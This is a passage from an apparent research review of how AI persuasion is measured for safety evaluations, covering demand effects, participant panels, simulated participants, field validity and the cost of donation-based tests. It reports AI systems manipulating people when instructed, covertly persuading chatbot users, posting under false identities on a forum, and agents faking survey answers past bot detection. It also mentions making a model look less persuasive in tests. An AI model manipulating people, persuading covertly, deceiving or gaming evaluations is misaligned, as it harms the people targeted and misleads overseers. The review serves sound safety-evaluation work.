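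The gap between the "more" and "less" groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the mild wording and about 0.6 with the strong wording. The table shows the results for two tasks in which participants had $1 to divide.

| Task | Mild wording: "less" | Mild wording: "more" | Strong wording: "less" | Strong wording: "more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give to another participant | 31.8¢ | 38.2¢ | 25.1¢ | 43.4¢ |
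| Invest in a risky project | 47.2¢ | 52.4¢ | 37.3¢ | 55.0¢ |

In another experiment, the same people made a choice twice, the second time with the strong wording. About 65% moved in the direction the researchers had asked for, 30% didn't change and 5% moved the other way.

Opinions seem harder to shift this way. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis. A third of those who weren't told picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Telling people the hypothesis made them more likely to pick it, but the treatment effects stayed about the same.

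Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants 25 cents for answering as the hypothesis predicted. Among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the offer increased the treatment effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment on support for war and by about 5 points in one on welfare. It made no detectable difference among people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics. So some participants can produce the expected result when paid to, but they don't seem to do it otherwise. Mummolo and Peterson calculated that, even on pessimistic assumptions, people who guess the hypothesis by themselves would inflate a typical effect by only 2 or 3 points. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports similar results among people recruited through Prolific. Learning the hypothesis changed what they thought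 the study was about but not their behaviour, judgements or attitudes.

These results are less reassuring if participants weren't paying attention, which is how the researcher Gaurav Sood explains why Mummolo and Peterson found so little effect. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses his objection. Mummolo and Peterson also suspected inattention, since many people couldn't identify a hypothesis they had read minutes earlier. Participants in an AI persuasion test may be more likely to notice what the researchers want, because they have to read and answer messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues excluded those who failed an engagement check. In a representative American panel, de Quidt and colleagues found that attentive participants responded more strongly to being told what the researchers wanted.

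Survey experiments also have protections that AI persuasion tests lack. Mummolo and Peterson point out that participants usually see only one version of the material, that it is buried in a longer questionnaire, and that nobody is there to give them cues. In an AI persuasion test, the conversation takes up most of the study, and the AI responds to whatever the participant writes.

Asking the same question before and after a persuasion attempt may do little harm by itself. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston reached that conclusion in 2021 and recommended the design. But *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that their evidence came from only six experiments, all with fairly professional survey-takers.

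In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested how much a dishonest researcher could distort a study's results. Using the strong wording, they urged one group to go higher and the comparison group to go lower, or the reverse. Their participants were students, Mechanical Turk workers and Prolific users, and one of the tasks was a donation to a food bank, with or without a matching gift. The researchers couldn't eliminate or reverse any of the three real effects they tested. But where they expected no difference between the groups, they could create a false one in the larger online samples.

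A developer comparing a new model with a nearly identical predecessor is like a researcher testing for an effect that is actually zero. But a false difference seems unlikely if participants get the same request from either model.

### Putting bounds on a donation effect

Researchers can add messages to their own studies that tell participants what result is expected, and use the responses to calculate how large or small the true effect might be. In a hypothetical study, participants talk to model A, model B or a neutral chatbot, then decide how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Before they decide, a third of each group reads that the researchers expect less giving than normal, a third reads that they expect more, and a third reads no message.

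| Conversation (invented data) | Told "less" | No message | Told "more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 17p | 20p | 22p |
| Model A | 36p | 40p | 42p |
| Model B | 39p | 43p | 45p |

Without any messages, model A's effect is 40 − 20 = 20p. To find the lowest plausible effect, the researchers compare people who talked to model A and read "less" with people who had the neutral chat and read "more":

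lower bound: 36 − 22 = 14p

upper bound: 42 − 17 = 25p

Pleasing the researchers can't explain the whole effect, because even the lower bound is well above zero. (A full analysis would widen the range further to allow for sampling error.)

Model B raises 3p more than model A, but the same calculation gives bounds on that difference of 39 − 42 = −3p and 45 − 36 = 9p, so it doesn't settle which model is better. The bounds are so wide because they allow for participants trying to please the researchers by giving less after one model and more after the other. De Quidt and colleagues therefore suggest also comparing groups that read the same message. Model B leads by 3p both among people who read "less" and among people who read "more", which suggests that its lead has little to do with what participants thought the researchers wanted.

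In one of their experiments, de Quidt and colleagues used bounds to check whether paying people made them press keys faster. The ordinary estimate of the effect of pay was 0.69 standard deviations. The bounds were 0.67 to 0.75 with the mild wording and 0.23 to 1.21 with the strong wording, so pay had an effect either way.

The method assumes that participants, on average, want to help the researchers rather than defy them, and that the message is a stronger hint than any they have already picked up. The second assumption is doubtful when an AI has just spent ten minutes asking participants for money, because they may not believe a sentence saying that the researchers expect small donations. In that case, both 36p and the lower bound of 14p would be too high. The strong wording is probably better for AI persuasion tests, although its bounds may be too wide to be useful. Participants who are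 used to being deceived may not believe either version.

The sharing task gives a rough idea of how much a wish to please could matter in the trial against fundraisers, where the AI raised donations by 21.3p out of £1. In the sharing task, the gap between "more" and "less" was 6.3p under the mild wording and 18.3p under the strong wording. If a wish to please added the whole gap to donations in the persuaded group and nothing in the control group, the AI's true effect would be 15p using the mild wording's gap and 3p using the strong wording's. The professional fundraisers' effect would fall from 6.6p to 0.3p even with the mild wording's gap. These figures are pessimistic and come from Americans sharing money with a stranger, so they can't replace a test in the same study. The AI's lead over the fundraisers is much less vulnerable to this problem, because both asked for the same money and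 participants weren't told which they were talking to.

### A clue from the petition experiments

In the second petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models use eight strategies to get signatures. Participants had a similar chance to guess what the researchers hoped for under every strategy, and all participants then answered the same questions about the petition. If guessing were enough to raise stated support, support should have risen after all eight strategies.

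The strategies' effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some weren't statistically significant. The demand effect on stated support was therefore probably small. It could have been larger only if the weakest strategies also put people off the cause or hid their purpose better than the others.

This argument doesn't work for signatures, because even the least effective strategy raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. That increase could come from persuasion, the ordinary effect of being asked, or a wish to oblige the researchers. So the experiment provides better evidence against a demand effect on what people said than on what they did.

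Directing the researchers' 25p to the petition's organisation cost participants nothing, yet the AI increased this by only 6.1 points, compared with 19.7 for signing the petition. This suggests that people didn't favour the organisation in every way they could. But the AI had asked for a signature, and someone who wanted to be helpful might have just signed.

### Why paying people doesn't solve the problem

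Real money makes it more expensive to please the researchers, but it doesn't stop people from wanting to. De Quidt and colleagues randomly assigned participants in some tasks to real or imaginary stakes of about $1. Both groups responded about equally to the researchers' stated wishes. De Quidt and colleagues suggest that $1 may be too little to matter, or that people who receive real money feel they owe the researchers something.

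Payment reduced the problem in the key-pressing task. With the strong wording, the gap between "more" and "less" was 0.78 standard deviations when people earned nothing and 0.23 when they earned one cent per 100 points. De Quidt and colleagues estimated that pleasing the researchers was worth about as much to participants as a 20% increase in that rate. Larger stakes might therefore reduce the problem in donation tests too, though nobody has shown how large they would have to be.

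The first petition experiment varied the bonus from 50p to £4. The AI raised donations by about 8p overall and by 12p among people with a bonus of £2 or more, which implies roughly 4p among the rest. Someone who wanted to look helpful as cheaply as possible could have given the same few extra pence from any bonus. But people may judge their generosity by the share of the bonus they give, and the increase was about 4% or 5% of the bonus whether it was large or small.

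Giving also depends on the options offered. In the usual dictator game, the least generous choice is to keep all the money. The economists John List (2007) and Nicholas Bardsley (2008) tested versions in which participants could also take some of the other person's money, and found that people were much less generous. Both argue that giving in the dictator game is largely a product of the experiment. Someone who gives 20p when the only choices are to give or keep may do so because they think an experimenter who hands them money and a list of possible gifts expects them to give something, rather than because they especially want to help.

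A donation slider from 0p to £1 also hints that participants are expected to give. The control group sees the slider too, but the hint may influence people more after an AI has talked to them about the charity for ten minutes.

Being watched can also change how much people give. de Quidt and colleagues compared their results with four dictator-game studies that varied how anonymous participants were and one in Sierra Leone that varied whether a white foreigner was present. These variations changed giving by about 21% on average, slightly more than the 17% gap they found with their own mild wording. Results differed across the studies, though, and at least one found little effect of anonymity. The economist George Loewenstein has suggested that elaborate promises of secrecy can lead participants to think the researchers expect them to be selfish.

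All this makes charity donations seem more susceptible to demand effects than investments or quiz answers, but there is little direct evidence of a difference. With the mild wording, the responses were largest in three tasks where people decided how to treat another participant, including the dictator game. But the gap was only slightly larger for giving (6.3 cents) than for investing (5.2 cents), and that difference could easily be due to chance. None of the 11 tasks was a quiz.

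A better reason to expect less bias in a quiz is that participants can't easily tell which answer would please the researchers. Some of Liu and colleagues' quiz takers may have thought they were supposed to follow their partner's advice, while others may have thought they were supposed to see through it. In a donation task, nearly every hint suggests that the researchers want participants to give.

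### Reducing the bias

de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the recent evidence and concluded that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. In an AI persuasion test, the most useful change may be to the control group. After a neutral chat about recycling, the chatbot could ask for a donation without giving any reasons. Both groups would then know what was wanted.

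Suppose people give 20p after a neutral chat, 26p after a neutral chat that ends in a request, and 40p after a persuasive chat. The arguments add 14p to the bare request. The other 6p may be partly a demand effect, but some of it would be real, since asking also raises money outside studies. A study with both control groups could report the full 20p effect and the 14p that depends on the arguments. Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group one-sided cards, which serve a similar purpose. People who read the cards can also guess which side the study is promoting, although the cards persuade them too.

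Researchers could also set aside £1 for each participant and £1 for the charity, and let them move money in either direction. Keeping the whole bonus would then be a middle option instead of the least generous one.

Anonymity is harder to arrange online, because someone has to work out how much to pay each participant. The panel company or the charity could handle the payments and tell the researchers only the total for each group. Participants also need to know that their choice won't affect whether the researchers approve their work. Mechanical Turk workers, for instance, need high approval rates to qualify for many studies.

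Another option is for an organisation that seems unconnected with the study to record the outcome. The petition experiments partly did this. Participants signed on a separate website, and the researchers did not store their names or email addresses. But participants reached the form through the study, so they could reasonably assume that the researchers would know whether they had signed. A charity could instead write to them a month later without mentioning the study. The researchers would need permission to share contact details, and honestly explaining why might reveal the connection. Hiding the connection would mean deceiving participants again.

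Contacting participants again after a long delay is more practical. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear. By then, participants would have to remember which side their partner had taken and still want to oblige. This is a good reason to think the 1.9 points of attitude change that remained after five to ten months were genuine, but it provides little evidence about the 11 points that had disappeared by then.

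Even the part of the effect that lasted may have come from some participants remembering their earlier answers and trying to be consistent, because the same researchers ran the follow-up and asked the same questions. A different research team could send the follow-up survey to a randomly chosen half of the participants. If the effect were about the same in both halves, a wish to please the original researchers would be an unlikely explanation.

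There is some evidence that attitude change lasts, which is a reason to doubt that participants were only giving the answer they thought was wanted. That argument doesn't work for donations, which cost participants real money, because no effect on them was detectable four and a half months later. This doesn't prove that the original donors were only being polite.

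## Who takes part, and whether results hold outside paid studies

Most participants in AI persuasion experiments belong to a paid panel, a pool of people who take online studies for money. A small bonus may matter more to them than to other people, and many have taken similar studies before. They also agree to spend several minutes talking to an AI that they might otherwise ignore.

### How a panel can affect the results

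Two panels could show the same attitude change but very different effects on donations because one is poorer. Moving a slider to report an attitude costs nothing, but giving up £1 is a bigger sacrifice for someone who relies on income from surveys.

Testing two models on the same panel removes some of this problem. But if few people on the panel can afford to give, both models may raise almost nothing and look equally persuasive, even though one would have raised much more than the other from richer participants.

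Regular participants also know what to expect. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations, or about 2.7 each. Someone who has already met one persuasive AI may recognise the next one sooner and argue back. Random assignment should spread these regulars evenly across groups, but one group can end up with more of them if people take part repeatedly and the researchers don't control which group they join. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found a sign of this in Anthropic's 2024 study, where people who read human-written arguments were much more likely to be repeat participants than people who read AI-written ones. If regulars are harder to persuade, the human arguments would have looked weaker than they were.

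### Participants in India, the UK and the US

The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, in which people talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided cards, had 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. For each of three topics, the researchers recorded whether people strengthened their belief, changed sides, made a free commitment (such as agreeing to sign a petition or consult an adviser) or committed money.

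All 12 of these outcomes differed between countries. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 pairwise tests. The two exceptions were both comparisons between India and the UK, on the share of people who changed sides on policy and the share who changed sides on finance.

In health and policy, participants in India were the most likely to make commitments, both free and financial, but the least likely to strengthen their beliefs. Whether they appear the easiest or the hardest to influence therefore depends on whether a study measures commitments or beliefs.

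British and American participants were more alike, with no significant difference in seven of 12 tests. They differed on money in all three subjects but never on free commitments. The size of the bonus may partly explain this. In the policy task it was $3 in the US and £3 in the UK, which is worth about a third more, and the Americans, who had less money to give up, were more likely to donate.

These results don't show that AI is more persuasive in one country than in another, because the tests pooled everyone in each country, including the people who only read the cards. Suppose 30% of people in one country donate after reading the cards and 33% after talking to the AI, while in another country the figures are 10% and 13%. The AI adds 3 percentage points in both, although the odds ratios differ (1.15 and 1.34). Akbulut and colleagues report the AI's effect relative to the cards only for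 the three countries combined.

Differences in income don't explain the Indian results well. The bonus in the policy task was ₹180, or about $2, which is a much larger share of average income in India than $3 is in the US. People should give less often when the bonus is worth more to them, yet participants in India gave more often. But they may have been much richer than the average Indian, in which case ₹180 might have mattered little to them.

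Some people's tendency to agree to whatever a survey offers them would fit the pattern better, and this tendency may be more common in some countries than in others. It would increase petition signatures, requests for advice, donations and purchases, because each began with an offer that people could accept or decline. It would affect beliefs less, because participants recorded those on a scale between two options. But the researchers didn't test this explanation, and the tasks also differed between countries. Participants in India discussed different policies, such as replacing farm subsidies with direct payments to farmers.

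For its safety report, Google tested Gemini 3 Pro only on people in the UK. The country comparison is a good reason not to assume that the model would have persuaded the same number of people elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the model would have persuaded more.

### Answers written by AI

Some participants in an online study may be bots. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that takes surveys by itself. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the agent's answers were indistinguishable from a person's and got past bot-detection methods. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

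This shows that AI agents can fake survey answers, but not how often they do. In a reply that the journal *PNAS* rejected, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and two follow-up papers overstate the problem and confuse separate risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a second study, which concluded that chatbots weren't yet infiltrating such data. Both teams have ties to Prolific, which has a commercial interest in the answer. Rothschild used to advise the company, and one of his co-authors and two of the second study's authors work there. But Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who wasn't involved in the second study, called it rigorous.

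Fraud by humans is better documented. The Association for Psychological Science reports that a researcher named Litman found people trading tips on how to get into paid surveys, and others buying and selling worker ID numbers. Litman concluded that apparent bots were often people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money.

Fraud can affect donations and attitudes differently. People who take surveys dishonestly for money will probably keep any bonus, and would tell an AI agent to do the same. If 10% of participants never give anything, a true effect of 20p among the rest will appear as 18p. People who answer without reading would reduce the effect on attitudes in the same way, but AI agents might increase it, because language models playing participants can be easier to persuade than people. If people move by 10 points and agents by 20, a sample with 10% agents will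 show an effect of 11 points. Fraud could therefore make people seem more willing to change their opinions, and less willing to give up money, than they are.

This depends on what the agents' owners tell them to do. Without instructions about the bonus, an agent might give it all away in both the persuaded and control groups, as ChatGPT-5.5 did with the whole prize when Maier and colleagues asked it directly. Those donations would make a panel look generous without showing any effect of persuasion.

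### Simulated participants

Some researchers use AI participants on purpose because they are much cheaper than people. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, compared about 1,200 American adults with two similarly sized sets of simulated participants. A language model played both sets, using the actual participants' traits in one and invented characters in the other. Human and simulated participants either read a fixed statement about climate change and plastic use or discussed the subject with a chatbot for up to five rounds.

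Both sets of simulated participants became significantly more favourable towards environmentally friendly behaviour, while the humans barely changed. The simulation that used real people's traits came closer to the human results but still overestimated the effect.

Before the main experiment, Doudkin and colleagues tested persuasion strategies on 15,000 simulated participants. The strategies they then tested on people hardly worked. A developer relying on the simulation would have greatly overestimated how persuasive its chatbot was. It is harder to tell whether simulated participants can rank chatbots correctly, because people barely responded to any version, so there was little difference to rank.

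Simulated participants can also change how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants contained a manipulative technique, about twice the share of its replies to people. The researchers think this is probably because real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation. They could also give the model more aggressive instructions in simulations than they could ethically use with people, which may explain some of the gap.

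A simulated participant can't show what people do with real money, and neither can the model that gives away imaginary dollars in OpenAI's MakeMePay. FAR.AI argues in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that language models can't reliably simulate people's beliefs. Its test avoids this problem by using a simulated user only to check whether a model will try to persuade.

### Getting people to listen

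The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as a process in which people must receive a message before they can accept it. Researchers who pay participants guarantee that they receive the message, so most experiments measure only whether people accept it. Chen and colleagues tried to account for both reception and acceptance.

In the first experiment, 5,198 people on Prolific talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. Claude and the teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower, in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three political issues, a newer Claude model did no better than ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

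Chen and colleagues then used simulations to estimate what a campaign would spend, including the cost of getting voters to engage. AI came to between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But campaigns could reach large numbers of people much more easily with traditional methods, so the researchers concluded that AI did not yet have substantially greater potential for mass persuasion. Later models may be more persuasive, which would lower the cost:

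cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one person to engage ÷ share of those people who are persuaded

If a conversation persuades 13% of people, each dollar spent per person on getting them to engage adds about $7.70 to the cost of persuading one voter. A campaign could halve that cost by using a model that is twice as persuasive or by getting people to engage for half the price.

Tappin, who worked on several of the experiments with Hackenburg, argues in the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers have focused too much on how strongly a message affects each person and too little on how many people it reaches. The possible gains from reach are larger. In the attitude experiments, the AI was only about one and a half times as persuasive as elite debaters, whereas one message can easily reach a thousand times as many people as another.

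Campaigns that used AI in the 2026 US midterm elections struggled to get people to engage. Tadepalli cites one campaign whose chatbot texted voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) notes that campaigns used such messages to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them, so the low reply rate is evidence about attention but weak evidence of how persuasive the chatbot was with those who replied.

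*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

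| Kind of persuasion | Effect in standard deviations | Effect on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 pp |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 pp |

Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. The study is the most direct evidence so far that results from paid conversations don't carry over to everyday use. It is less clear why the hidden persuasion did so little. People may rarely have brought up the policy, or the chatbot may have argued too gently. The effect of the open conversation also probably had less time to fade.

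The result may not apply to subjects that people raise themselves. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, for example, people were already shopping for books when they talked to the chatbot, and its promotion strongly affected their choices.

A method with a far smaller effect per person could still persuade more people if it reaches enough of them. If a chatbot with 10 million users shifted 1% of them on a policy through hidden persuasion, it would persuade 100,000 people. If a campaign instead texted 10 million voters, 1.7% replied, and an open conversation shifted 21% of those, it would persuade about 36,000. Kalla's estimate of 1 point is too small to treat as exact, and only someone who controls the chatbot could use hidden persuasion this way.

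Public disapproval may make it even harder for campaigns to get people to engage. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge a description of a campaign conversation. People found the conversation less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when the campaign wanted to persuade rather than inform them, and when they would be talking to an AI rather than a person. They also trusted the organisation less in both cases.

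Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that such reactions could limit how many people AI campaigns reach. However, willingness to take part in the conversation, the most relevant outcome here, was not among the five on which AI consistently did worse. People were also judging an imaginary conversation, and their answers may not predict whether they would reply to a real message.

### The missing effects of AI persuasion

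Several writers asked in autumn 2026 why AI could beat professional persuaders in experiments yet seemed to have so little influence outside them. Tadepalli notes that US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that, but lost heavily and did worse than the polls had predicted. Tadepalli also notes that the foreign influence operations using ChatGPT that OpenAI described in its first report on the subject failed to engage real audiences.

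This evidence is weaker than it looks. AI has been most persuasive in conversations, which advertisements made with AI don't provide. Election results also have many causes. The polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, an error that could easily hide a one-point effect of AI in the Republicans' favour. OpenAI began publishing its reports in 2024, before the models that beat professional fundraisers existed, and the reports can cover only operations the company caught.

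Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy because participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their views strongly, and tend to trust the AI. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch puts AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional, and objects that the fundraising trial involved only fractions of a pound. This estimate is compatible with the experimental results because Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include attracting attention and building relationships, and an AI that is excellent in a ten-minute chat could still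 be poor at getting people to start one.

Linch also describes a case where AI was very persuasive outside a paid study. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post replies on ChangeMyView, and their accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of users. When OpenAI had paid people to rate GPT-4o's arguments, the model had ranked only around the 78th percentile. The two percentiles measure different things, and some of the Zurich accounts used false identities, including that of a rape victim. Still, the ratings seem to have understated how persuasive the model could be on the forum. This fits Tadepalli's and Simon's explanation, because posters there have asked for counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to compete for their attention.

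If attention is the main obstacle, the experiments can accurately measure how AI affects people who listen but still be a poor guide to how many people it will affect. That is more reassuring about elections than about fraud, because a campaign with a 1.7% reply rate has failed to reach most voters, while a scammer who gets the same rate from a million messages has 17,000 potential victims.

### How well laboratory results predict field results

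Older research suggests that laboratory experiments can be a fairly good guide to which treatments work best elsewhere. Coppock and Green (2015) reviewed social science experiments run both in the laboratory and in the field, and found a rank correlation of .73 between the two. They warned that researchers choose such pairs unsystematically and publish them selectively, which may distort the figure. A high rank correlation is also compatible with much smaller effects in the field, because the ranking would stay the same even if every effect shrank to a tenth of its size.

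Saccardo and colleagues (2024) found a case where the ranking didn't hold. They texted patients messages based on ideas that had raised people's stated intentions to get vaccinated in an online study, but the messages did not detectably increase vaccinations compared with an ordinary reminder. Because the online study measured intentions, this failure doesn't show whether a choice with real consequences would have predicted vaccinations better.

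Donating from a study bonus is closer to donating at home than saying you intend to donate is. But a donor at home also has to answer a message, trust the link and find a bank card, and can give up at any point.

These extra steps could reverse the ranking of two persuaders. In the fundraising trial, the AI raised an extra 21.3p per person and the professional fundraisers an extra 6.6p. If those amounts held outside the trial, but only 1.7% of people replied to the AI while 6% stopped to talk to the fundraisers, the AI would raise about 0.36p per person contacted and the fundraisers about 0.40p.

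## Whether safety evaluations should adopt incentivised endpoints

A developer might doubt that a better endpoint is worth paying for if a model's results can change outside the study. Developers could switch to measuring what people do with real money, keep relying on how persuasive people say the AI was, or require both.

### The case for costly choices

Most of the harms that developers fear from persuasive AI are actions, so a test that records only what people say leaves developers guessing what people would do. That guess can be badly wrong. In the petition experiments, a strategy that did well at changing attitudes produced the fewest signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to know how AI affects behaviour "urgently need to measure behavioural outcomes".

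Developers also have an interest in low scores, since a model that looks unpersuasive is easier to release. A developer could lower a model's persuasiveness ratings by making its style plainer, without making it less able to raise money. It would be harder to lower donations without making the model worse at raising money.

The main objection is that these tests measure a different action from the one people fear, and one action can be a poor guide to another. The doubt about using attitudes to predict donations also applies to using donations to predict fraud. In the second petition experiment, the AI had a much smaller effect on where people sent the researchers' 25p than on whether they signed. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in finance, health and public policy didn't predict one another well, and recommend testing a model in each area where people are likely to use it.

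This is a good argument against relying on a single donation task, but a weaker one against costly choices in general, because a participant who gives up 50p has at least accepted a loss.

### The case for stated measures

Some harms, such as false beliefs about vaccines, may never lead to a choice that researchers could attach money to, but an attitude scale can detect them directly.

Studies that use attitude scales can also need fewer people. In the second petition experiment, the best and worst strategies for changing support for the petition were 0.23 standard deviations apart, which a study could detect with roughly 300 people per group. The best and worst strategies for getting signatures were 7.5 points apart, which would take about 700 per group to detect.

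The best evidence for stated measures comes from research on messages written by people, where ranking messages by their effect on intentions gave much the same order as ranking them by their effect on behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* therefore recommends measuring intentions when measuring behaviour isn't practical.

Tests without participants have a separate justification. If manipulation harms people even when it fails, as Akbulut and colleagues argue, a developer should measure a model's attempts, which it can reliably observe before release. Testing with simulated users costs less than recruiting people and suits frequent model updates. Google's framework requires a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model, but for later versions Google may run lighter tests, including automated ones, to confirm that the model is still below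 the threshold.

However, a sensitive measure helps only if it detects the difference that matters. If researchers had compared the petition strategies by their effect on attitudes, with 300 people per group, they could have confidently chosen the wrong strategy for getting signatures. Counting a model's attempts has a similar problem, because Akbulut and colleagues found no consistent relationship between attempts and success.

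These arguments give little support for using persuasiveness ratings. The argument about false beliefs supports measuring attitude change instead, because a rating measures a participant's opinion of the chatbot, not their beliefs about a topic such as vaccines. The argument about speed supports using automated tests as a first screen.

Speed is also less of an obstacle than it seems. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 8,000 responses for their first petition experiment in six days, and developers already use slower studies. When Google assessed whether Gemini 3 Pro could help someone build a biological weapon, it considered early results from a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. The trial used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google still found the results useful. A persuasion trial of an earlier model could inform a release decision in the same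 way.

### The case for using both

Attitudes and costly choices can each miss what the other detects, so a developer learns most from the combination.

| Attitudes | Costly choices | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Change | The model changes minds and gets people to act |
| Change | No detectable change | People changed their minds but not enough to pay, or moved the slider out of politeness |
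| No detectable change | Change | The model mobilised people who already agreed, or pressed them into acting |
| No detectable change | No detectable change | Any effect was too small for the study to detect |

Measuring both attitudes and choices also gives a developer more results to choose from. If a study has five independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). A developer could reduce false alarms by acting only when attitudes and choices both show an effect, but it would miss more real effects. If each measure has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the two are independent, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

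The developer can limit this problem by deciding how each measure will be used before the study starts. Attitude change could trigger a review for harms such as false beliefs about vaccines, and costly choices could trigger one for harms such as fraud. Ratings could help explain the results but would never trigger a review. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5%, the developer could test each trigger at the 2.5% level, which takes about a fifth more people. Recruiting them seems reasonable in order to cover both kinds of harm, so the main remaining objection is the expense of measuring costly choices.

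### What the tests would cost

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two models, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = 15.7 × s² ÷ d²

Here s is the standard deviation of participants' results, and 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 2 is there because chance affects both groups' averages.

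The table applies the formula to a difference of 3 points, using illustrative values of s. The payment figures are for an assumed 15-minute session at £12 an hour, the rate in both Hackenburg projects, plus a £1 bonus in the donation study. The researchers pay the £1 whether the participant keeps it or gives it away.

| Endpoint | Illustrative s | People per group | Payments for two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
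| Attitude on a 0–100 scale | 20 | 700 | £4,200 |
| Share of a £1 bonus donated | 40 | 2,800 | £22,400 |
| Yes-or-no choice, with about half saying yes | 50 | 4,400 | £26,400 |

These totals leave out the panel's commission, staff time and the cost of running the models. Most of the donation study's extra cost comes from recruiting more people, since the bonuses account for only £5,600.

The illustrative values are close to the standard deviations implied by the published results. In the comparison of AI with experts, the AI's lead over the fundraisers had a margin of error of 3.4p, with groups of 1,528 and 1,019 people. That implies a standard deviation of about 43p, and the two comparisons with the control group imply 40p and 41p. For attitudes, the comparison between the slowed-down AI and the coached debaters implies a standard deviation of about 21 points. These figures are rough because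 the published analyses also account for differences between individual persuaders.

Attitudes vary less here partly because researchers can ask the same question before the chat and adjust for the answer. If final attitudes have a standard deviation of 30 and a correlation of .75 with the first answers, the adjustment reduces the standard deviation to about 20 (30 × √(1 − .75²)) and cuts the number of people needed by more than half. A person can't donate the same money twice. Researchers can instead ask beforehand how willing the person is to donate, but the answer predicts the donation less precisely and may reveal the study's purpose.

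The table also makes attitudes look more sensitive than they may be, because a difference of 3 points doesn't mean the same thing on each scale. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points on attitudes and by 14.7p on donations. With the illustrative values of s, a study would need about 180 people per group to detect the difference in attitudes and about 120 for the difference in donations. The two trials used different models and instructions, so the comparison isn't clean, but it shows that studies of costly choices don't always need more people.

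Detecting a three-point difference is also demanding. O'Keefe and Hoeken found an average difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between two versions of a message. That would be 8p on the donation scale, and about 390 people per group would be enough to detect it.

In the book-shopping experiment, Salvi and colleagues compared five frontier models and found no significant differences between them. But each way of shopping had about 400 participants, or roughly 80 per model, so the experiment was likely to detect only differences larger than 20 percentage points. Competing models may differ by less than that. Detecting a 3-point difference would have required more than 4,000 people per model.

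Safety evaluations may run out of participants before they run out of money. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as Prolific, their timetable and their budget allowed, rather than calculating how many they needed. A developer that tests several models a year would use up new participants quickly.

### Setting a threshold

To set a threshold on a behavioural endpoint, a developer has to connect a few pence in a study to serious harm outside it. Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals use a new model to message 10 million people. If 1.7% reply and the model gets an extra 5% of those to send £2,000, the additional loss is:

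10,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.05 × £2,000 = £17 million

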